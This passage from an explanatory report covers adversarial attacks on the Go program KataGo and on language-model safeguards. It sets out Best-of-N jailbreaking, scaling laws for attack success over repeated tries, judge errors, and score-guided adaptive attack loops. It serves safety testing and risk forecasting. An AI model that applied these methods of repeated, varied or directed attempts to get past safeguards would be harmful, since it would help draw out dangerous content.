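The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the networks they targeted, so a tester who stopped at one of those rounds might have concluded that the flaw was gone. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those networks even when they searched a lot. The team concludes that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training, and that those networks were no more robust than the last one.

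A real attacker wouldn't have taken part in the nine rounds, so the team took the early adversary from before the discovery of loops and trained it directly against the final network. It still learned a cyclic attack. With less than 5% of the network's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, but the page *Iterated adversarial training* reports that it won only 4% at 4,096. More training didn't help. Another adversary, tuned from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits and also failed against deeper search. The defence had therefore achieved something, since the original adversary had quickly progressed from beating KataGo at low visit counts to beating it at high ones.

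The defence also made the network worse at ordinary Go. The defended network lost 66% of its games against the June 2022 version it started from when both used 4,096 visits. Go is a zero-sum game, so in principle a player can be both as strong as possible and impossible to exploit, but a network with limited training may face a trade-off between the two.

All nine adversaries attacked cyclic groups. Their attacks differed in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. The networks seem to have learned each variation more or less separately, which is a bad way to learn about loops because there are an enormous number of variations. For example, the group inside may be alive or dead, and the loop may or may not be racing another group for liberties.

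Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the network to resist them. Tseng and colleagues take some hope from this, because if defending against any known attack takes little computing power, training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. That would require a much more efficient way to find attacks. The alternative is a network that learns the general idea from fewer examples.

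### Replacing the convolutional network

The cyclic attack worked on at least six Go programs, all of which are known or thought to use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer updates each point using only the points near it, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. A loop can stretch across much of the board, so convolutions were an obvious possible cause of the flaw.

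To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which every point can use information from every other point within a single layer. They trained it through self-play with a method close to KataGo's. It reached roughly top-human strength at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having trained against it. That is surprisingly good for a player that loses to human novices. After tuning, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged cyclic groups even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

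The tuning took about 410 GPU-days, almost three-quarters as many as it took to train the transformer. So although the experiment is good evidence that the transformer had the flaw, it is poor evidence that the flaw could be exploited with little compute in a transformer trained for as long as KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause. The experiment shows that a program can have this flaw without convolutions, but it doesn't show whether convolutions make the flaw worse. They accept that a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem.

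Some evidence suggests that convolutions make the flaw worse. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions in which the original adversary had already set up a loop against KataGo, and played each position 30 times. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network and 24% of the time against the mixed network. But the attack was static, and nobody trained an adversary against the mixed network. The repaired KataGo had also looked safe against the original adversary until somebody trained a new one.

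### The remaining suspects

Convolutional and transformer programs both learned from self-play, in which opponents rarely exploit a weak cyclic group. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play more than any other remaining explanation for the flaw.

Ju and colleagues, however, trained 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional network still misjudged cyclic groups. Perhaps self-play matters mainly because it produces few cyclic groups, and human games also contain few. This is only weak evidence, because the networks were small and far weaker than KataGo, and may have lost some of the positions because they played worse in general.

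In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu defended his idea that KataGo miscounts liberties around a loop. He pointed out that KataGo consistently fails on problems with a large loop but solves similar problems without one.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* includes a variation on this idea, in which the network miscounts eyes instead of liberties. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two separate eyes is safe from capture. In training, groups with two or more eyes almost always survive. If a network passes part of an eye around a loop and counts it several times, it will rate the group as certainly safe. This would explain KataGo's extreme confidence better than miscounted liberties, because a group with many liberties can still die.

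A transformer doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, but it could still learn to, since the method works for nearly every group that comes up.

If the problem is a lack of varied opponents, other training methods might help. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of strategies, or using the approach behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that was trained toward a strategy no opponent can exploit. Neither method has had a comparable test on a superhuman Go program.

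### Harder to exploit, but still exploitable

The table compares the undefended network with the repaired ones. The training figures include the earlier adversaries from which each new one developed.

| KataGo network | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 2,223 | 97% | not reported (72% at 10 million) |
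| May 2023, hand-made positions | 3,378 | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | 4,476 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024, hand-made positions | 3,671 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 7,337 | 59% | 42% |

The repairs made KataGo harder to exploit when it searches deeply. Every new adversary in the table needed more training than the original and won less often. The gift adversary and the one trained directly against the final network needed less training than the original, but deeper search protected KataGo much better against them. The undefended network lost 72% of its games at 10 million visits, while the repaired networks lost a smaller share with less than a hundredth as many visits.

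The table doesn't show steady progress, however. The May 2024 network had trained for longer than the December 2023 network, and on positions from the adversary that beat the December network. Yet it lost more often, to an adversary with less training. The December adversary probably wasn't the best one available, and a better one would probably have beaten the December network more often too. Each win rate in the table is therefore a minimum for how often that network can be beaten.

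KataGo's developers have removed other weaknesses more successfully. Their patch against passing too early stopped the pass attack completely, because they could write the remedy as a rule. They also used hand-made positions to fix KataGo's play in the "flying dagger", a complicated opening that earlier programs often got wrong. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, this opening weakness seems to have reappeared in the research team's transformer, which had trained without those positions. Examples can cover most of an opening because it is a fairly specific sequence of moves, but cyclic groups can appear almost anywhere on the board and in far more forms.

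### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network seems to be the latest that anyone has tested against a newly trained adversary. Since then, KataGo has added support for transformer networks, in an update on 29 July 2026. According to its update log, they are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The main training run began switching to them in late August, and its strongest network is now a transformer.

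Cyclic groups do not appear in the log. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe an optional feature from October 2025 that deals with blind spots in general. If a user steps forward through a game until KataGo's search finds a move it had missed, the program can use that result when the user steps back. This could help someone study a cyclic position, but the feature is off by default and works only once the search has found the right move.

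The new networks can compare distant parts of the board directly. If their training still includes cyclic positions, they also combine two defences that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. They may well be harder to exploit than any earlier version. But each defence failed on its own, so it would be surprising if the combination held up against a new adversary at every superhuman setting. Ke Jie was probably talking about older networks when he said in August 2026 that people could beat the best engines by "playing dumb".

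### Is Go an easy case for the defender?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easy to defend. The program is vastly better than its human opponents, and an attacker can only play legal moves. The defenders also knew which attack to prepare for, and it was simple enough to explain to a beginner. The team argues that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in messier real-world tasks.

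That argument leaves out how much the setting helps the attacker. Anyone can download KataGo and feed any position into its network. The adversary can practise for as long as needed against an opponent that never changes, and every game ends with a clear win or loss to learn from. Nobody watches for suspicious play or bans the adversary. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can do both, and can also change the system during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating during an attack, but they tested only frozen networks.

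Go is therefore a better guide to AI systems that people can download and attack in private than to systems behind a monitored service. The exact win rates and costs probably don't apply to either kind of system. Even in Go, they depend heavily on how much KataGo searches and which adversary the team trained.

Repairs to other AI systems may fail in the same way. The networks were trained on many cyclic attacks and learned to beat those, but they didn't learn the general idea that a loop of stones can be captured. Monitoring or limits on access would have made it harder for an attacker to find the cases the training had missed, but wouldn't have taught the networks that idea.

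Developers also train language models on known attacks, and could face the same problem. A person can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation, but KataGo can learn only from games. A language model can read an explanation of an attack, which might help it recognise variations that its training never covered. The Go experiments can't show whether this would work reliably against an adversary that searches for exceptions.

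## How does repeated trying turn a rare failure into a likely one, and can a small test predict it?

The Go adversaries had to learn where KataGo's flaw lay, but an attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer from a language model just by repeating the request. The model samples its answers at random, so it may refuse ninety-nine times and comply on the hundredth. Researchers measure this with ASR@N, the attack success rate when the attacker has N tries at each request.

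### One request, then many

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the other tries. All $N$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

While $N$ is much smaller than $1/p$, the chance of at least one failure is close to $Np$, so doubling the tries roughly doubles the chance. As in the earlier 1-in-10,000 example, the chance reaches about 63% at $1/p$ tries and about 95% at $3/p$.

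A test set contains many requests, and some are much harder to get through than others. If there are $K$ requests and request $i$ has success probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^N.$$

Suppose that half the requests succeed on 1 try in 100 and the other half on 1 try in 10,000.

| Tries per request | Easier half | Harder half | All requests | If every request had the average rate |
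|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 100% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

The last column shows what a tester would predict from the average rate alone. At 1,000 tries, the prediction is 99%, but the actual figure is 55%. The easier half accounts for 99% of the successes in single tries, so a tester who counts them learns almost nothing about the harder half.

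The difference can be much larger than this. In Franco's tests of Anthropic's models, static templates succeeded on 0.04% of tries against one model. If every request had that rate, 10,000 independent tries on each would break 98% of them. The average would also be 0.04% if 0.2% of the requests had a 20% rate and the rest had no chance, but then no number of tries would break more than 0.2% of them.

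### The Best-of-N power law

Later work on this question builds on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024). The team took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and sent each one up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the text. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, a single unchanged attempt succeeded on 0.6% of the requests. With the random changes, 100 tries succeeded on 41% of them and 10,000 tries on 78%. On GPT-4o, 10,000 tries succeeded on 89%.

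Across many models, the results fell close to the curve

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model. Once most requests have fallen, the left side is close to the share of requests that nobody has broken yet. The law then says that every tenfold increase in tries multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor. If the Claude figures continued along such a curve, 100,000 tries would break about 88%.

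The team also fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and extended it to predict results at 10,000. For text attacks, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break, and underestimates are worse than overestimates in a safety test.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is surprising here, because the chance that every try fails on any one request shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. They checked each request in the Best-of-N data and found that it did behave exponentially, and that the power law appears only in the average across requests.

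The power law comes from the hardest requests, those with the smallest chance $p$ of being broken on a single try. After $N$ tries, nearly all requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ have been broken, and nearly all those with $p$ well below it have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$. Suppose that for every 100 requests with $p$ below 1 in 100, there are 40 below 1 in 1,000 and 16 below 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tries then leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.4. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law at large $N$ if and only if the share of very hard requests shrinks in this way.

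This also explained why the curve for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had fallen faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the decline.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$ this gives

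$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The fraction with the gamma functions is just a constant, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the unbroken share shrinks. The version they mostly use removes the constant by starting from a result the tester has already measured at a smaller number of tries, $n$:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

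For example, suppose 100 tries break 70% of requests and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.4. At 1,000 tries the unbroken share should be $30\% \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or about 12%, so ASR@1,000 should be about 88%. At 10,000 tries it should be about 95%. (A larger $\alpha$ means that risk grows faster. Feng and colleagues state the reverse at one point, which contradicts their own formula.)

The method was tested on 12 combinations of three attacks, two victim models and two automated judges. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries (ASR@1,000) with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

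The baseline assumes that each request's true success rate equals its observed rate. If a request has no successes in 100 tries, the baseline predicts that the attack will never succeed. This is a serious error for the requests that matter most, so the baseline is easy to beat. For example, random text changes broke 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 tries, by one judge's count. The baseline predicted 77.2%, and the Beta method predicted 89.4%.

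The Beta method's largest error was 6 points. Nine of its 12 predictions were too low, mostly by a small amount.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar Beta model and explained why fitting a line to the observed success curve works badly. All the points on the curve come from the same set of tries, so one lucky success shifts many of them together. The curve may also follow one power law at small $N$ and a different one at large $N$, and a short test measures only the first. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

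Kazdan and colleagues also suggest a better way to use a limited number of tests. A persistent attacker will succeed almost immediately whether a request has a 25% or a 75% success rate, so measuring such rates more precisely wastes tests. At each step, their method tries a request with the fewest successes so far. In simulations it helped most when a few very hard requests were mixed in with many easy ones.

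### An attack can start behind and finish ahead

Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that gets harmful requests past safeguards. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better with one try per request. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 tries they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

This can happen when one attack works very well on some requests and hardly at all on others. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest starts with a success rate of 10% but can never pass 50%. A second attack that succeeds 2% of the time on every request starts at 2%, overtakes the first at 35 tries, and reaches 87% at 100.

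Ranking attacks by single tries can lead a defender to focus on the wrong threat. Ranking defences this way has the same problem, because a defence that blocks most easy successes but none of the hard ones will look excellent against one try and may add little protection against 10,000.

### Does the curve bend?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a law with an extra term:

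$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

The first part is the power law, and the second is an exponential that appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing. Without that minimum, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains.

Breaking the last few requests takes far fewer tries if the unbroken share falls exponentially than if it follows a power law. Suppose 10% of requests are unbroken after 1,000 tries, and an attacker wants to reduce that to 1%. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, this takes 100,000 tries in total. If each try has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking any given request, it takes at most about 2,300 more tries.

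Halder and colleagues report that the power law holds when the attacker sends plain requests. When they added text that an algorithm optimised to bypass safeguards, the curves for small Llama models moved closer to an exponential. A stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law even under attack. Their explanation is that a strong enough attack raises the chance of failure on every request, including the safest, and that better safeguards prevent this.

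*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) replied that some of this has simpler explanations. Any test set is finite, so it has a hardest request. Once all the others have been broken, the curve depends only on that request, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken always falls exponentially with more tries. The same thing happens in the table at the start of this section. After about 1,000 tries only the harder half is left, and the unbroken share then shrinks as a plain exponential.

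To check this, Biroli drew random subsets from a set of 400 requests. As requests were added, the curve bent at higher numbers of tries. If the bend came from a minimum chance of failure shared by all requests, adding more requests would eventually stop moving it.

This accounts well for the bend in Biroli's own data. It is a weaker answer to Halder and colleagues, because most of Biroli's experiments used random noise and none used the optimised text that produced Halder's strongest bends. Repeating the subset test with optimised attacks would do much to settle whether the explanation also covers those bends.

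Biroli also claims that there was never a fixed exponent. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. A tenfold increase in tries leaves 47% of the unbroken requests still unbroken at the first value and 13% at the second. The finite test set can't explain the rise, because no single request dominated the average in this range. A forecast that fixes the exponent at an early measurement will underestimate the attacker, which may be why so many of Feng and colleagues' predictions were slightly low.

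Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve, which makes extremely hard requests rarer. Using up to 100 random variations of each request, this model predicted the results for up to 10,000 variations on two Qwen models. Its estimates of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.6 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta model on the same data.

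The test behind those forecasts was large, however. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations of all 400 requests, or 12 million answers in total, to predict a run of only 4 million. The method did extend to a hundred times as many variations, but the forecast took three times as many answers as the run itself. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' forecasts used only a tenth as many tries as the results they predicted.

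The disagreement over these laws makes little difference to a rough estimate of how many requests 1,000 tries will break, since a factor of 1.6 in an unbroken share of 5% is about three percentage points. It matters a great deal for the last few requests, especially if those are the most dangerous.

### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

The curves so far describe an attacker who repeats the same requests. A company about to release a model also wants to know whether any of the millions of different queries it will receive could bring out something dangerous. That depends on the queries that do so most easily, so the company can ignore the hardest ones.

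Jones and colleagues approached this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the worst flood in a century, for example. Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that one query in $n$ has a higher probability of producing bad behaviour. They found that $-\log Q(n)$ often falls as a power of $n$, so they fitted that relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it to larger $n$.

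Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

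Most of the experiments targeted Claude models from 2024 and concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the team used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the team's main method.

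To limit computation, the team usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's internal scores. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its tries 75% of the time.

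They also forecast the chance that at least one query in a whole deployment goes wrong,

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even when no single query reliably causes one. A million queries with a 1-in-100,000 chance each would almost certainly produce a failure, but repeating any one of them a few hundred times probably wouldn't. From 1,000 test queries, the team forecast this chance for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

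An estimate that is off by a factor of 20 can still be useful when the alternative is a test that found nothing. A company could use it to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a thousand, but not to tell whether to expect one dangerous answer a year or one a month.

### What the forecasts take for granted

All of these methods assume that later tries resemble earlier ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, or deployments where users send different kinds of queries from those in the test. Kazdan and colleagues also exclude attackers who learn from feedback, who can succeed far more often than the curves predict. An attacker can also succeed less often if the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

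Even if an attacker learns nothing from earlier tries, the chance of success depends on whether each try uses a new wording or repeats an old one. Suppose half of all possible wordings of a request succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. An attacker who sends 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of success. One who picks a single wording and sends it 100 times has a 43% chance, because half the time that wording never works. Biroli proves that, for a fixed number of answers, new variations are always at least as good as repeats.

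Hughes and colleagues found that, with 500 tries, making random changes to a text succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often on three leading models as sending the same text again. When they re-sent the exact texts that had worked, these produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time. Their method, Best-of-N, mostly finds lucky combinations, so its successes are less reusable than the cyclic attack in Go. A text that works 30% of the time is still a great improvement for anyone who wants the same answer again.

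The choice of requests matters too, because a few very hard ones determine the far end of the curve. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values describe one set of requests and may not carry over to another. Within a set, the forecasts are fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues used only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.9. Biroli fitted the model on half of the 400 requests and predicted the other half, which usually worked well. In one case, where the far end of the curve depended on only one or two requests, the typical error rose to a factor of nearly three.

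Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard for one model tended to be hard for others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. A tester could therefore use earlier models to work out which requests need the most tries. The correlations were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a model with a different kind of safeguard.

The Beta model also assumes that every request has some chance of succeeding, however small, so its predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If some requests can never succeed, the true rate will level off below 100%, and the forecast won't show it. Testing can't easily settle whether such requests exist, because a tiny chance of success is hard to distinguish from none.

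There is also little evidence about the strongest current models. Biroli used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Hughes and colleagues tested leading models, as did Jones and colleagues, but those models date from 2024. The formula for a single request holds for any model if the tries are independent, but nobody has shown that the spread of difficulty looks the same in a system with much better safeguards.

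### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read millions of answers, so researchers usually have another AI model judge which ones are harmful. Small judging errors build up over many tries, just as small failure rates do. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000. After 3,000 tries at a request that never produces anything harmful, there is a 95% chance that the judge has flagged at least one answer as harmful.

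Biroli had two judges score the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe, while the classifier that comes with HarmBench flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the verdicts. Only 14% of the answers Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged.

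Granite's errors were worst on the hardest requests. Of 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged on the 20 hardest requests, two were harmful. With Granite as the only judge, all 400 requests were counted as drawing a harmful answer within 10,000 variations, but 39 of them never did when both judges had to agree. Granite's mistakes therefore account for part of the far end of the curve, where the competing laws disagree most.

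Judges also miss harmful answers. Biroli checked 96 answers that both judges had passed and found three that were harmful, counting partial and degraded answers. Three is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but answers that both judges passed made up about 95% of the run. Even if only 1% of them were harmful, there would be more harmful answers among them than among all the flagged ones.

Biroli's forecasts were about as accurate with either judge as with both. This is only limited reassurance, because a method can predict a judge's verdicts very well even when those verdicts are a poor measure of harm.

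Researchers disagree about how much of Best-of-N's success is real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's flags that were correct. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. But *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated sampling was still highly effective after correction. It estimated the chance that the judge was right about at least one of a request's flagged answers, and most successful requests had several flagged answers.

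The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. One flag in thousands of tries is weak evidence, while twenty flags on the same request are much stronger evidence unless the judge is making the same mistake each time.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that resending requests unchanged did work, but the measured success rate depended on how success was judged. The rate was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when an AI judge assessed the content, and 42% in an informal check by hand.

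One remedy, from *The Great Pretender* (2026), is to ask the judge several times and count a success only if every verdict agrees. This removes random errors, but not those where the judge misreads the same answer every time. Granite's errors were concentrated on particular requests, so unanimous verdicts might not have removed them.

Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, which is better still but creates a different problem. Their program usually stopped attacking a request once an attempt appeared to succeed. If a person later overturned that verdict, they counted the request as unbroken, even though the attack had tries left. This made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seem to level off at high $N$, which could easily be mistaken for a limit on what repetition can achieve.

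### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent tries at one request and every try fails. If the true success rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 failed tries, the rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 1,000 tries will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

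This is close to the worst case consistent with the test, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. The Beta model gives a more typical figure, in which a request that has survived $n$ tries has a chance of about $2^{-\alpha}$ of surviving $n$ more. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, that is 76%, so doubling the number of tries would break about a quarter of the surviving requests.

But a tester can estimate $\alpha$ only if some requests have gotten past the safeguards. If none have, the tester has no curve to fit and can only use the rule of three. Forecasts based on counting successes are therefore least useful for the systems with the best safeguards, where testers most want them.

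A clean result is even weaker evidence about any one request if the tester spreads the tries across many requests. With 1,000 clean tries spread evenly over 100 requests, each request gets only ten tries, and any one request could still have a success rate of 26%. That may be acceptable if the concern is the average user, but not if an attacker wants one particular answer.

Ruling out an attack by testing alone also takes a very large number of tries. To be 95% confident that an attacker with $N$ tries has no more than a 1% chance of success, a tester has to show that $p$ is below about $0.01/N$. By the rule of three, this takes $300N$ tries at the same request without a single success. For an attacker with 10,000 tries, the tester needs 3 million.

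A developer who can read the model's internal scores can calculate the probability of a harmful answer directly, as Jones and colleagues did. This can reveal a one-in-a-billion chance without a billion tries. But the calculation covers only the exact wording the developer checks, and a model can usually give the same information in many other words.

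## Why does directed search find failures that random testing misses?

Random testing finds failures only as often as they occur. An attacker can do far better if they know which changes to an input bring the system closer to failing. Image classifiers are the best-understood case, because simple geometry predicts roughly how close the nearest failure is.

### How far away is the nearest error?

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all, so it is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The images that the classifier gets wrong form a region of that space. A tester can look for this region by adding noise to an image, shifting each number by a random amount drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, is the width of the noise.

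Suppose the classifier gets the original image right but gets a share $m$ of its noisy versions wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with the case where the edge of the error region is flat. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

$$d = \sigma\, z(m),$$

where $z(m)$ is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability $m$.

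| Error rate in random noise | Distance to the nearest error, in noise widths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 |

A typical noisy image is much further from the original than any of these. For an image of $n$ numbers, the distance is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 388 noise widths here.

The gap is so large because only movement straight toward the boundary matters. Random noise spreads its 388 widths over 150,528 directions, so it usually moves the image only about one width along that line. At a 1% error rate, the boundary is 2.33 widths away, so noise rarely crosses it. An adversary can put the whole change into the right direction, and so needs a change of only 2.33 widths, about 167 times smaller than typical noise.

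Making the classifier more reliable in noise hinders random testing far more than directed search. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million means that a random tester needs ten thousand times as many images to find an error. But it only doubles the distance to the nearest error, which is still over 80 times closer than a typical noisy image. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very heavy noise, the error rate would have to be below one in $10^{15}$ to keep the nearest error more than 5 units away, and people can hardly see a 5-unit change.

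The adversary's advantage comes from the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, typical noise moves a point 1.73 widths, less than the 2.33 widths to the nearest error.

### Does the formula fit real classifiers?

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers for two standard sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier erred 1% of the time. They then searched for the nearest error using the gradient, which shows how to change every pixel at once to make an error more likely. The search takes a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

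For most images, the nearest error the search found was about as far away as the formula predicted. In one example, the model labeled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the original photograph, and the search found one at 0.189. A typical noisy version was 31.4 away. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error at 0.024.

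A related theorem holds for error regions of any shape. If $m$ is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within $\sigma z(m)$ of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender. But the theorem covers only the noisy images, and the original image could be further from any error.

This happened with a classifier of handwritten digits. Adversarial training seems to have made it treat each pixel as either black or white, which wipes out small changes. It resisted small attacks well, but it was only 78% accurate in random noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary classifier. Errors were common in noise but uncommon close to the original images, so the formula would have been badly wrong.

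### Image defences that only blocked the search

An attacker who knows that an error is nearby still has to find the direction that leads to it in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The gradient provides that direction. Many early defences for image classifiers made the gradient useless without moving the errors any further away. The usual attacks failed, so the defences looked strong until Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several of them in 2018 with attacks that worked around the unusable gradient.

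Ford and colleagues later tested a range of these broken defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on images with random noise, and none improved accuracy. This result would have been a useful warning at the time, because a defence that moves the nearest errors farther from an image should usually reduce errors in noise too. Random testing can therefore reveal something about an adversary's chances, if the tester knows how errors in noise relate to the nearest errors.

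By 2019 researchers had published hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers, but Ford and colleagues knew of only one whose reported robustness an outside group had confirmed. That paper used a form of adversarial training that keeps searching for new attacks as the model trains. Classifiers trained on a fixed collection of attacks had failed quickly against new ones, much as the repaired KataGo later did.

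### Searching without a gradient

None of these distances carry over to text, where even changing one word is a discrete change and the gradient guides the search less reliably. The random text changes in Best-of-N give a kind of error rate under noise, but no known formula converts that rate into a distance to the nearest failure.

An attacker without a gradient can still direct its search if some other signal shows which failed attempts came closest. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened needs about 5,000 tries on average, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 40. The adversary in Go similarly used a score to learn how to steer games towards positions that KataGo misjudged.

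Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one worked, selects the most promising and updates the method of producing new ones. They point out that if the score recorded only success or failure, the search would be little better than random. Their automated search therefore used a second language model to read the target model's response and rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

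They used four kinds of search:

- Gradient-based search calculates which changes of wording should help, using the model's weights. They used it against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model on its own scores. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each example.
- Evolutionary search asks a language model to rewrite the best attempts so far, while keeping a varied pool of candidates. It could query the victim up to 800 times per scenario.
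- Human attackers read the victim's responses and use their own judgement.

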